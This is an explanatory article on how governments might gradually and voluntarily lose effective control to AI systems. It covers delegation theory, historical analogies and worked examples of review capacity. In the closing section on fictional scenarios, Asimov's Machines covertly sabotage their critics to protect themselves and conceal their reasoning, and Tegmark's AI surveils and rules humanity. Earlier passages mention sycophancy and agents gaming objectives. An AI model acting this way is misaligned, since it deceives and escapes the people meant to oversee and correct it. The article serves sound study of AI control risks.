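# Governance by AI systems and the gradual, voluntary surrender of human control

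## What governance by AI is, and the claim about surrendering control

Governance by AI is the use of artificial intelligence systems to make, or in practice settle, public decisions that officials, judges or legislators used to make. These decisions may be small and numerous, such as who gets a benefit or which tax return an inspector opens, or large, such as what a new regulation requires. Governments have automated parts of their work for decades, mostly with little notice outside public administration. AI safety researchers took up the subject because of the claim that a society could hand over its government one useful step at a time, without anyone seizing power, until people could no longer steer the systems that ran it. People might even accept this if they lived well.

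The claim depends on a few terms that people often use loosely. *Delegation* means giving a task or decision to an agent while keeping, at least on paper, the right to take it back. *Formal control* is the legal right to overrule, change or switch off a system. *Effective control* is the practical ability to do those things, and to understand the system well enough to know when to do them. A *surrender of control* is a loss of effective control through choices that people made or accepted without being forced. A government can therefore surrender control of something while keeping all its legal powers over it. Surrender is hard to observe because statutes and organisation charts record only formal control.

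### From advice to rule-making

Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues (2025), in *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)*, sort the uses of algorithms in government by how much people still decide. Governing "through" algorithms gives software bounded, repetitive work under direct supervision, as when a tax system applies fixed rules to standard returns. Governing "with" algorithms is closer to a partnership, in which planning software models the effects of a policy and human planners use the results in their own deliberations. Governing "by" algorithms shifts much of the decision to the system, as when policing software allocates patrols, and officials often review recommendations instead of working out solutions themselves. Their general definition of algorithmic government requires continued human oversight. That is reasonable to want, but it is awkward as part of a definition because whether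 oversight continues is the question in dispute.

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* applies a similar scale, taken from the debate about military drones, to tax enforcement. With a human *in* the loop, the system picks targets for an audit only when an official asks it to. With a human *on* the loop, it sorts through the data continuously and issues recommendations or even court summonses, and officials choose whether to carry them out. With the human *out* of the loop, the system decides everything.

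Both scales mainly concern how a system applies rules or handles particular decisions. The claim about surrendering control also concerns who writes the rules, so a more useful scale runs from AI that advises officials, to AI that decides with human sign-off, to AI that also writes the rules.

An invented benefits office shows how an institution might move along it. The office's thirty caseworkers decide 600 claims for housing support a day, or twenty each, which allows about 24 minutes a claim in an eight-hour day. By law, a caseworker can grant or refuse a claim, the head of the office can overrule the caseworker, and the minister can change the eligibility rules or cancel any software contract.

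The office first buys an AI system that reads each file and drafts a recommendation. Caseworkers still read the files, and they notice when a draft is wrong because last year they decided such claims without AI drafts. The office learns from their disagreements where the system is weak. The backlog disappears. Effective control may even increase at this stage, because the head of the office, who could never follow what thirty people were deciding, now has a searchable record of every recommendation and every departure from it.

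Because the drafts are good, the office moves to sign-off, in which the system decides and an official approves the decision before the letter goes out. This is a form of *human review*, in which a person checks an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. The office keeps five people for this work, and each approves 120 claims a day. That leaves four minutes a claim, which is long enough to read the system's summary but too short to read the file. Formal control has not changed, since an official signs every letter and may refuse to sign. But *assessability*, the ability of those who delegate to understand and judge the agent's decisions, has shrunk. Danaher points out that some systems rely on factors too complex for people to understand, which may leave reviewers unable to question the result. Here, the four-minute limit would be an obstacle even if the system's reasoning were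 perfectly clear. *Contestability*, the ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and get it changed, is weaker too, because a claimant who appeals reaches another official with the same summary and the same four minutes.

Then rents rise and the eligibility rules need revising. The ministry's policy staff used to do this using caseworkers' complaints, but most of the caseworkers have gone, and only the system holds detailed information about the claims. The ministry asks it to draft the new table of allowances and, a year later, the criteria themselves. The minister signs a package of revisions every quarter. Because the system can easily apply long, detailed rules, the rules grow until nobody could administer them by hand. The ministry has reached *dependency*, reliance that makes delegation hard or impossible to reverse. The minister can still cancel the contract at any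 time, but 600 claims would arrive that day. Even if the ministry's five officials knew how to decide them, they could get through only 100 at the old pace.

No one in this story lost a legal power or did anything obviously foolish. The story is not evidence about real offices, and the office could have kept fifteen caseworkers, had them decide a random sample of claims each week without seeing the system's answer, and compared the results. That would have preserved a good deal of effective control, but it would also have cost money, and the office bought the system in large part to save money.

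### Algocracy and older plans for rule by information system

The idea that software can govern people without anyone giving an order is older than present-day AI. The sociologist A. Aneesh called it *algocracy*, the rule of the algorithm. Aneesh's Stanford working paper *Technologically Coded Authority: The Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies* (2002) draws on about fifty formal interviews, and a similar number of informal ones, with programmers and executives at about twenty firms in the United States and India. American companies were cutting layers of middle management, and Aneesh thought that control had moved into the software, whereas some scholars thought that bureaucratic control was ending.

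Aneesh distinguished three ways of running an organisation, which are bureaucracy (rule through offices), surveillance (rule through watching) and algocracy (rule through code). His example of algocracy is a bank teller who fills in a form on a screen and cannot type the address into the phone number field. The program makes this impossible without a supervisor forbidding it or punishing the teller for trying. Aneesh concluded that such authority does not need legitimacy in Max Weber's sense, because nobody has to persuade a person who has no other option. In *Virtual Migration* (2006), he extended the idea to Indian programmers who worked for American companies without leaving India, arguing that a "rule of code" organised their labour across the distance.

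His subject was the workplace. Danaher applied the term "algocracy" to public decisions, using it for systems in which algorithms structure and constrain how people can take part in those decisions and understand them. He uses the term neutrally and explicitly excludes machines that seize government for their own ends. He argues separately that algocracy threatens legitimacy.

Governments tried to manage whole economies through information systems well before the word existed. The Soviet Union began OGAS, a project for a nationwide computer network, in 1962 but denied it the necessary funding in 1970. Chile got further with its own project, which Medina's *Project Cybersyn* traces to July 1971. That month Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British specialist in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and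 living things. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising industry faster than it could learn to manage it. By the end of 1971 it had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries.

Beer's design had four parts. A network of telex machines would send daily production figures to a single mainframe computer, where statistical software would distinguish the start of a trend from a temporary fluctuation. An economic simulator would let officials try out policies, and an operations room would bring the information together for decision-makers. Beer hoped that expert knowledge would guide policy in place of bureaucratic politics. In October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt, the government used the telex network to direct fuel and materials and to find open roads. By Beer's account, the network carried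 2,000 messages a day. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before its builders could complete it (Medina, 2011, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*).

Cybersyn, sometimes cited as a first attempt at government by computer, belongs at the advisory end of the range. Beer wanted workers to control its use and to build the models of their own factories, though opposition critics saw it as a new form of state surveillance. It also provides little evidence about dependency. The government relied on the telex machines during the strike, but the coup came before anyone could find out whether ministers would stop questioning the forecasts.

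### Surrender, coup and takeover

A surrender of control differs from two other ways people might lose control of a state. In a coup, a person or a small group seizes the government, and AI could help them by doing the work of soldiers, police and clerks who might refuse to take part. Humans still rule afterwards, but far fewer of them do. In an AI takeover, AI systems take power against the wishes of the people who built or ran them. Most AI risk scenarios are of this kind and involve a fairly sudden event, such as a jump in capabilities or a coordinated betrayal.

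People can surrender control to AI without anyone plotting it or any machine disobeying. This surrender is the political part of a wider thesis, *gradual disempowerment*, which holds that replacing people with AI step by step could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* identifies competition as the main cause, because machines become more competitive than people in almost every role, from labour and decision-making to companionship. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, describes a vicious cycle in which people voluntarily grant AI systems more and more power. He expects this even if developers solve *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. The benefits office fits this description because its system did everything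 the ministry asked, and better alignment would not have given the five officials more time.

The boundary between surrendering control to AI and a coup is not always sharp. *A. Aneesh, Virtual Migration*, a review of the 2006 book, describes control as flowing both to computers and to the people who program and run them. A ministry that cannot check its own system cannot easily tell whether someone at the supplier has tampered with it, so surrendering control could make a coup easier. But the two call for different precautions, and evidence that one is likely is not evidence that the other is.

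### Why a comfortable loss of influence might still be a catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) uses the term *relative disempowerment* for a future in which people keep substantial wealth but gradually lose influence over how the economy runs. Labour's share of national income falls toward zero, while capital ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income keeps people comfortable. The economy thrives by the usual measures, which could hide the change. In government, relative disempowerment means that people remain well off but lose influence over how society is run. In the more extreme outcome, *absolute disempowerment*, people also lose the means to secure their basic needs.

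The distinction between the two may not last long. People who live on an income they cannot defend are comfortable only as long as the arrangement happens to provide for them. Mowshowitz thinks humans would be unlikely to survive the gradual process for long. A partial comparison is the *rentier state*, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on its citizens. Such a state can afford to treat its citizens generously, and it needs relatively little from them.

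Even if the comfort lasted, *Gradual Disempowerment* would still count the outcome as an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward ends of its own choosing. The paper cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would fit that definition, and so could a future that people survive but cannot change.

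The argument depends mostly on the loss of control being permanent. People have lived under governments they could not influence for much of history, and many of those governments eventually fell. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, and they must never again have a realistic means of restoring it. The paper rates influence from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective influence). A low score describes a single moment, so it does not show whether people could recover. The score also does not show how influence is divided among people, and the paper grants that assessing influence involves value judgements about which forms matter. Most people alive today have very little say in where civilisation is going, so a critic may fairly ask how much they would lose.

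### The claim as a chain of five links

Put in order, the claim that governments could surrender control to AI runs as follows.

1. **Adoption.** Governments give AI systems public decisions, and go beyond advice to sign-off and rule-making.
2. **Dependency.** They let the staff, skills and procedures that once did the work disappear, so that doing without the systems becomes very costly.
3. **Loss of checking and reversal.** Officials, courts and legislatures can no longer judge what the systems decide or take the decisions back, although they keep the legal right to do so.
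4. **Spread.** The same arrangement takes hold in many states, leaving few governments that work differently and could serve as a model or a source of help.
5. **Acceptance.** Populations go along with it, whether because they approve, because they are comfortable, or because they do not notice.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than it seems when read as a story. If, for illustration, each of the five links had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). At 50 per cent a link, it would have about a 3 per cent chance. The order is also somewhat artificial, since public acceptance could help or stop a programme at any point, and a single state could surrender control without the fourth link. That would be grave for its citizens, but outsiders might still help them undo it.

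The step from dependency to loss of control is the most doubtful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explicitly says that dependence need not lead to disempowerment, and notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change objectives, rules and authority. Modern states depend completely on electricity, but the grid does not govern them. AI in government would be different if a state depended on it and it also made the state's decisions, including how far to rely on AI.

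## Theory: how a state could slip out of human control without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, explains how a government could escape human control without anyone seizing power. The argument starts from the state's dependence on people. The authors use "alignment" broadly, to mean how far any system, including a state, gives people what they want. Voters and campaigners align a government deliberately. Its need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers also aligns it, though nobody intends this, and the authors suspect that this need may matter more than elections do. People rarely notice the effect of this need because every state so far has depended on them.

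Governments have seized property, revoked rights and organised mass murder even while depending on people for everything they did. But even totalitarian states needed human agents in their police forces, and the paper argues that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove this limit on how badly a state can treat its people.

### What governments need people for

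The paper's argument about taxes follows the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that institutions became responsive because rulers needed things from their populations. A state that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to fund schools, and a state that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Tax collection itself requires cooperation, since no tax office could force everyone to pay. If AI systems came to do most of the work, taxes on their profits would fund the state, which would then have less reason to educate its citizens or bargain with them. The paper cites as a precedent the rentier state, which can buy the loyalty of its elites and its army with oil money.

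If a government badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from, the army may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both of these checks on the government, and might let it break up a protest before the protest put pressure on anyone. This part of the argument supports fears of a coup at least as well as fears of a surrender to AI. Humans have lost control of an automated army only if even the president cannot effectively control it.

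People also write, interpret and enforce the law, with some discretion. Citizens already have bargaining power from taxes and military service, and legal and administrative work also teaches them how the state operates and gives them many small chances to soften a bad rule. The paper argues that if AI systems drafted the statutes and decided the cases, the law could become too complex for people to use without AI.

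These changes could happen separately, and they require very different amounts of AI. The tax argument holds only if machines replace most human labour across the economy, and the security argument requires reliable autonomous forces. A ministry could lose the ability to administer its own rules with much less AI, as the hypothetical benefits office did, so the administrative argument is the most plausible in the near term. This loss of control would also be the most limited, because a population that still pays the taxes and staffs the army has strong means of forcing a change.

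### Why governments might do it anyway

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives three reasons for governments to adopt AI despite these dangers. States compete, and a country that relies on people for defence and economic planning may fall behind one that gives more power to machines. AI systems are also cheaper than officials over the long run and can put a new regulation into effect almost at once. Finally, rulers want control, and AI systems do not take bribes, build their own power bases or object on moral grounds as human officials do, provided that someone succeeds in controlling them. A ruler who replaces disobedient officials with a system nobody can check will not be able to see whether it disobeys too.

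*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process in business. Each gain in speed makes human managers slower by comparison, so firms need still more AI to keep pace, and control erodes through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the idea to public institutions after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The paper argues that institutions would come to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and would rationally remove it. This seems too quick. Institutions do face pressure to save money, but they do not always yield to it. Legislatures hold several readings of a bill and courts empanel juries, although both are slow and costly, because people value what the delay gives them.

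Changes in the economy and in culture could strengthen the pressure on the state. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Remedies for these changes can also give the state more power over its citizens. If AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI to pay everyone an income, people keep their living standards, but the state gains economic leverage over them and they lose the leverage they had as taxpayers. Similarly, a government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI-made culture gains power over what they read and believe.

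*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, proposes taxing AI early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Early action would at least let voters set the terms while they still have bargaining power. But a state that depends on AI tax revenue closely resembles the rentier state the proposal is meant to avoid, so citizens would also need some guarantee of influence over how the government spends that revenue.

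The links between economy, culture and state can also carry good influences. A prosperous and well-organised public might use its wealth to correct its government, as publics sometimes have. Kulveit and his co-authors expect harmful influences to prevail because similar incentives to replace people operate in all three areas at once. They do not measure how strong these incentives are, but they propose metrics that could help, such as the complexity of legislation, AI's share of national income and AI's role in forming policy.

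### Delegating to an agent that knows more

Principal-agent theory, from economics and political science, explains why a government that no longer needs its citizens might also lose control of the AI systems that replace them. A *principal* gives a task to an *agent*, whose aims or information differ from the principal's. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling showed in 1976 that this difference always costs something. The principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends money on reassuring the principal (*bonding*), and some bad decisions get through anyway (the *residual loss*). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies these categories to AI. Letting an AI agent take more actions without asking lowers the cost of monitoring and raises the residual loss.

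An agent can cause such losses without being selfish. An AI system told to resolve complaints quickly may close them unresolved, because no one can fully specify an objective. It may also act on information that the principal never sees and would have rejected. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that agents may hand work to subagents, so a ministry could depend on systems it did not choose. Agency law has long treated a principal's control over a human agent as incomplete, so incomplete control of AI does not in itself mean that anything has gone wrong.

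Delegating can be sensible even when the agent's aims differ somewhat from the principal's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) compares how well the principal would do on the problems she would face alone with how well the agent would do on the problems it would face. The problems may differ because a more capable agent can reach opportunities that she cannot. The invented benefits ministry's intricate rules might have served claimants better on the whole. If so, each decision to delegate was rational, even though together the decisions led to dependency.

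In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) apply principal-agent theory to public administration and find that most of the standard model's assumptions fit AI reasonably well. One exception is the assumption that the principal has the bargaining power to offer the agent a take-it-or-leave-it contract. Governments often accept the supplier's terms, and they cannot easily threaten to leave once a system has replaced their own experts.

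Wuttke and colleagues identify assessability, dependency and contestability as the main points of tension, and each corresponds to a tool that principals ordinarily use to control an agent. To monitor an agent, a principal must be able to assess its work. To dismiss it, the principal needs a replacement, which a dependent principal lacks. When monitoring fails, a principal can still learn from the complaints of the people affected, but only if they have a way to contest decisions. A government can manage if one of these tools is weakened. A town that cannot follow its water engineer's calculations can still hire another engineer, and residents will complain if the water is brown. The danger is greatest when all three tools fail together, and losing one tends to weaken the others, since a ministry that has dismissed its experts is also worse at judging complaints.

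In 2020, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl described a dilemma of delegation. Principals look for competent agents, but an agent far more competent than its principal becomes hard to monitor or overrule, and can end up holding power over the principal. Wuttke and colleagues conclude that AI in government could produce "failure by success", in which early gains lead to wider use and then to loss of control. In their survey experiment, drawing citizens' attention to such risks lowered trust.

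Greater competence does not always give the agent control, though. Patients cannot assess a surgeon's technique and passengers cannot fly the plane, but surgeons and pilots do not rule over them. People get second opinions, regulators investigate accidents, and other professionals can recognise bad work. The dilemma is most serious when nobody else is competent to judge the agent. If governments kept several independent AI systems, these might check one another, provided they did not share the same faults.

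A competent agent can also influence the principal before the principal decides. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on economic models of communication in which someone with private information steers another person's choice by revealing facts selectively. An AI system that picks the options and describes their trade-offs is in the same position. An official may choose freely among the three options in its briefing without ever learning that a fourth existed.

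### The Chancellor Trap

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) finds the same problem in the administrative history of imperial China. It distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process the information that governing requires. Emperors always had *auctoritas*, but they could not see conditions across their territory or read every petition, so whoever filtered the reports and drafted the replies came to hold much of the *potestas*.

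Niu pairs three episodes with features of present-day AI. In one, from the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse, then prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer. After that, officials were too frightened to contradict him. Niu compares this with language models trained on human ratings, which can learn to agree with users because raters reward agreement.

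In the Tang dynasty, emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages past a slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually gained authority to decide which reports went first. A famine report that reached the emperor after he had approved a military campaign could not affect that decision, even if it was accurate. The modern counterpart is software that searches a government's files, ranks the results and passes only the top few to a language model or an official.

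The Ming case is more instructive. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of chief minister in 1380 so that he could rule directly, but one man could not deal with all the petitions, and a secretariat grew up to attach a proposed reply to each. The emperor could approve a reply with a stroke of red ink, but to reject it he had to think the matter through from the beginning. Abolishing the office, as a critic of overly powerful ministers might recommend, had moved power to another set of intermediaries because the volume of paperwork had not changed. A minister who cancelled an AI contract without hiring caseworkers would have the same difficulty.

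These historical episodes are limited evidence. Zhao Gao wanted to revolt and was testing whether the court would obey him, so his story illustrates ambition better than administrative drift. Niu also chose the episodes to match particular weaknesses of AI systems, so they show that power can move in these ways, but not how often it does.

Niu adds a small statistical test, using annual data for ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. If digital administration absorbs failures before outsiders hear of them, countries should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures as their administrations digitise. Niu measured digitisation with a United Nations index of online government services and counted failures using the AI Incident Database, which is based on public reports. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance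 that the database recorded any incident in the country the following year. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size, and is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. Another version of the test is significant at the usual 5 per cent level but uses data from only six countries. Among recorded incidents, digitisation made no clear difference to the rate.

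These results give the theory little support. An index of online services does not measure whether AI filters files or drafts decisions, and a country might have fewer recorded failures because its administration works well. Niu accepts that the data cannot show whether a country has few failures or only few recorded ones, and treats the test only as a check on whether the mechanism is plausible. The paper cites Australia's Robodebt automated debt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as examples of harm that built up quietly in highly digitised states.

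The proposed remedies do not depend on the statistics. A system should record the documents it found but left out, with the reason for each exclusion, so that auditors can look for patterns. Officials should have to inspect the evidence or write down their reasons before they approve an important draft. An office independent of the people who improve a system's scores should be able to block its release. Each draft should come with a case against it and a record of how the official chose between the two. All of these steps take up reviewers' time. Niu expects that governments will have to impose such delays through procurement rules and regulation, because private firms have incentives to avoid them.

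### How much can reviewers check?

Suppose a national benefits agency has 200 reviewers, each with 1,500 hours a year for checking AI decisions. A proper check takes 15 minutes, so together they can check 1.2 million decisions a year (200 × 1,500 × 4), which at first is every decision the agency makes. Because AI lowers the cost of each decision, the agency begins to reassess every claimant every month, and its total rises to 12 million a year. The same staff can now check 10 per cent. Then a budget cut leaves 50 reviewers, who can check 300,000 decisions, or 2.5 per cent.

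Whether the agency has lost 97.5 per cent of its control depends on what the checks are for.

The agency's 50 reviewers are more than enough to find out how often the system is wrong. If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 10,000 would normally put the estimated error rate within about 0.3 percentage points of the true figure. Reviewing that sample would take 2,500 hours, the work of fewer than two reviewers. The precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so it would hardly change whether the agency made one million decisions or 12 million.

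Fifty reviewers are far too few to correct the mistakes. An error rate of 2 per cent means 240,000 wrong decisions a year. If the reviewers picked their 300,000 cases at random and caught every error in them, they would correct 6,000 and leave 234,000. If a risk score could direct them to 300,000 cases containing half of all the errors, they would correct 120,000, twenty times as many. All 200 reviewers, checking a random 10 per cent of decisions, would correct only 24,000.

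But targeting misses some errors. If the score comes from the same system that makes the decisions, it will tend to miss the errors the system is confident about, and reviewers will see only the kinds of mistake the agency already knows how to look for. The agency therefore needs both methods. It could check a random sample of 10,000 cases and 290,000 high-risk ones. If targeting worked as well as before, the targeted checks would still correct about 116,000 errors, and the random sample would show whether they were missing others.

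Rare errors are harder to detect by sampling. If a fault affects only 600 of the 12 million decisions, all concerning people with an unusual kind of foreign pension, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none of them. A workable appeals process might reveal the fault sooner, since the people affected know that something has gone wrong, so sampling cannot fully replace the right to contest decisions.

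The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise errors. If they defer to the system and catch only half the errors, the estimated error rate will be 1 per cent, and a larger sample will only make that wrong estimate more precise. Having reviewers decide the cases without seeing the system's answer would reduce this problem. It would not reveal bad rules, because a sample of decisions shows only whether the system applied the rules correctly. But there are few enough rules for people to read, and a legislature could check criteria that affect all 12 million decisions by carefully examining one page.

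A shortage of reviewers may also change the rules. Peterson (2026) models this formally in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. If an AI process handles a share *x* of all cases and sends a share *q* of those to a person because they are uncertain, then *x* × *q* cannot exceed the share of all cases that people can review. In the benefits agency, where AI handles every case, *q* can be at most 10 per cent with 200 reviewers and 2.5 per cent with 50. If the system classes 10 per cent of cases as uncertain and only 50 reviewers remain, the agency must hire more reviewers, use AI for fewer cases or redefine "uncertain". Peterson expects institutions that expand their use of AI to count fewer cases as uncertain and standardise the treatment of the rest.

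Standardisation makes violations easier to detect, but it also makes it easier to learn which actions are acceptable. Peterson worries about a later government that wants to abuse its powers while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, it would have to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively, and some might refuse or talk to the press. With an AI review process, it could keep submitting different versions of an action until one passed.

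The basic version of the model gives the chance that such a government succeeds by this route as

*p* = 1 − exp[−(μ₀ + η*xs*)],

where μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists without the standardised process, *s* is the degree of standardisation and η is lower when safeguards are stronger. With invented values of 0.05 for μ₀ and 1 for η, the chance is about 13 per cent when *x* and *s* are both 0.3, and about 58 per cent when both are 0.9. Since *x* and *s* multiply each other, standardisation does little harm in a small system and much more in a large one. At low levels it may reduce the overall danger by deterring blatant abuse. Beyond some point, further standardisation can add more danger than it removes. Peterson also shows how temporary pressure to modernise can have lasting effects, because later democratic governments may undo only part of what they inherit.

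The model is not based on data, and the danger it describes comes from people misusing an obedient system. Still, it suggests that more review procedures may not be enough. Peterson recommends considering how much insiders, as well as overseers, learn from a procedure. The model's safeguards include limits on how many versions of an action officials can try and faster remedies for people harmed.

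### Objections and replies

The debate about gradual disempowerment is young. In a 2025 interim research post, *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, GideonF called the literature small but growing, and thanked four of the six people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* for their mentorship. Agreement within such a small group is weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent researchers.

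*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a new legal form for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment partly by noting that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that elections may survive but mean less. Politicians may ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A new minister with a mandate for change would find the same systems, the same supplier and nobody who knew how to do the work differently.

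The British Crown lost much of its power through civil war, an execution and the removal of another king. It is therefore a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed, though it does show that formal authority can outlast power, since the king still assents to every Act of Parliament. Voters also would not need to understand an AI system to object to its results, and a party could promise to rehire caseworkers and raise taxes to pay for them. Voting would fail as a safeguard if the system's failures stayed hidden, as Niu fears, or if the state had become too dependent on AI to keep such a promise. Even a long failure need not be permanent in the sense that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires, since an electorate might rebuild its civil service after twenty bad years.

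Citizens could also use AI to watch the state, which seriously weakens the review-capacity argument because that argument counts only human reviewers. A newspaper or a claimants' association with a good AI system might read millions of published decisions and find the pension fault in an afternoon. *Gradual Disempowerment* partly accepts this point and lists AI delegates that would represent people's interests as a possible remedy. But it warns that human review of government AI may come to depend on yet more AI, which people would also have to assess. Citizens would also need access to the files, and a government might keep the most capable systems for itself. If they found a fault, they would still need a court or a minister able to act on it. These obstacles are reasons to secure access and remedies early, but they do not show that AI would favour the state over its critics.

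Another objection is that if developers can make AI systems do what people want, then people can tell the systems to preserve human control. The benefits ministry could instruct its system to report when staff skills were running low, or to draft only rules that a caseworker could apply by hand. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, describes the paper as useful for showing how competition contributes to the dangers of misaligned AI and concentrated human power. The notes express doubt that much risk remains beyond those two dangers, arguing that the convincing versions of the story involve either misalignment or a small group of people gaining power.

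Much depends on whom government AI serves. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards personal rule. If it serves the state as an institution, it may protect the institution's budget and routines while the people nominally in charge approve whatever it produces. A sceptic can answer that those people have strong reasons to anticipate this and change the instructions, and that a system which really served the state's stated purposes would protect its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* responds that preserving human control is expensive and slows governments down, so they will be tempted to give it up, and countries that refuse may lose ground to those that give in. It therefore regards most limits on AI's influence as stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

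Alignment therefore makes it possible to preserve human control, but someone still has to want to preserve it and accept the drawbacks of doing so. The objection does narrow what is distinctive about the thesis. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its co-authors agreed that the paper says too little about its relation to AI takeover, and thought that gradual disempowerment would make a takeover more likely. The thesis may be more useful as an account of how states become vulnerable than as a separate route to catastrophe.

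Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the story of gradual disempowerment gives technology a momentum of its own and includes only feedback that makes matters worse. But people interpret what is happening to them, and they organise, strike, campaign and resist. He expects the prospect of very advanced AI to cause major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives, and calls such a break a "social singularity". AI adoption might then stop, reverse or take different forms in different countries. He considers a smooth slide into disempowerment one possibility among many, and not a very likely one.

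Kulveit and his co-authors considered whether people would notice and coordinate. They answered "not necessarily", because pressures in the economy, culture and government reinforce one another, but wrote that intervention was still possible. Their argument is less deterministic than Jedlička suggests, but it does not explain why opposition would lose. The mechanisms he says they neglected include lock-in, which would favour their conclusion, and he does not estimate whether resistance would be stronger. Public anger might be easiest to mobilise against sudden job losses or a visible scandal. People have much less to organise against when a ministry slowly stops training caseworkers, especially if their payments arrive on time.

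## Scenarios: AI-run law shared by several states

A country that surrendered control to AI would have few others to ask for help if many of them had put the same AI systems in charge of the same rules. No group of states has done this, so the fullest descriptions of such an arrangement come from a short story, a popular science book and a forecast written as fiction.

### Advice that nobody can afford to ignore

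"The Evitable Conflict", the short story that closes Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), is set in the middle of the twenty-first century, when 3.3 billion people live in four Regions. Each Region has an administrator and a Machine, an enormous computer that works out what the Region should produce and where. The Machines have no police or other means of making anyone obey, but people follow their recommendations because the results are good. War, famine and unemployment have ended, and it hardly matters who owns a factory, since any sensible owner would run it as the Machine recommends.

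No one in the story formally gives up power, and the administrators disagree about how much they have lost. The head of the Eastern Region admits that his job is largely a sinecure. His counterpart in the Tropics calls the Machine a convenience and thinks his people could manage without it, though more slowly. He may be right about the Tropics, but the East feeds 1.7 billion people largely on yeast. The yeast comes in about two thousand strains with different nutritional needs, and the industry has grown twenty-fold in a decade of planning by the Machine. The East has come to depend on the Machine because it worked so well, and switching it off would now endanger the food supply.

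Engineers cannot check the Machines either. They designed each generation with the help of the previous one, and after ten generations no human can follow the calculations. When small errors appear, such as a surplus of steel and a late canal, the World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, suspects sabotage by an anti-Machine society and plans to ban it. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that a ban would fail because the Machines learn how far each executive tends to disobey and adjust their instructions to compensate. She thinks they made the errors on purpose so that their opponents would lose influential jobs without anyone being badly hurt, because they judge that humanity would suffer if people destroyed them. She also thinks people cannot take back control, because the Machines run the economy.

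Calvin admits she is guessing, and the Machine refuses to explain itself. Byerley cannot tell a faulty Machine from one that is quietly removing its critics, because both would produce the same small errors. He keeps his legal powers but cannot find out whether he needs to use them. This makes the story a good illustration of lost effective control. Its least realistic element is the guarantee of good intentions. Asimov's robots obey a First Law against harming people, which the Machines extend to humanity as a whole. Without that law, Calvin would have little reason to think the outcome might be wonderful.

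### One ruler and many local laws

The Machines hide their plans partly to spare people's pride, whereas *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes a society in which everyone knows that an AI is in charge. In this "benevolent dictator" scenario, a small team called the Omegas builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and takes over the world before competitors can catch up. Once the team has worked out how to make the AI want people to flourish, it voluntarily hands control to the AI. The world's states do not give up control voluntarily, because the Omegas seize it from them.

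People live in luxury, free of poverty and disease, in sectors devoted to interests such as learning, art, religion or parties. Universal rules ban harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence, and each sector can add its own rules. Someone who breaks a sector's rule can either accept the punishment or leave the sector forever. In Tegmark's example, two women fall in love in a sector that imprisons people for homosexuality. They can avoid prison by leaving, but they will never again see friends who stay.

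This arrangement is an ingenious way to unite societies with different values, because they need to share only a few rules and people can move between them. But the AI sets those shared rules, which include limits on family size, and nobody can leave its jurisdiction. Everyone has a bracelet or implant that lets the AI watch, sedate or execute them, so people cannot take back control.

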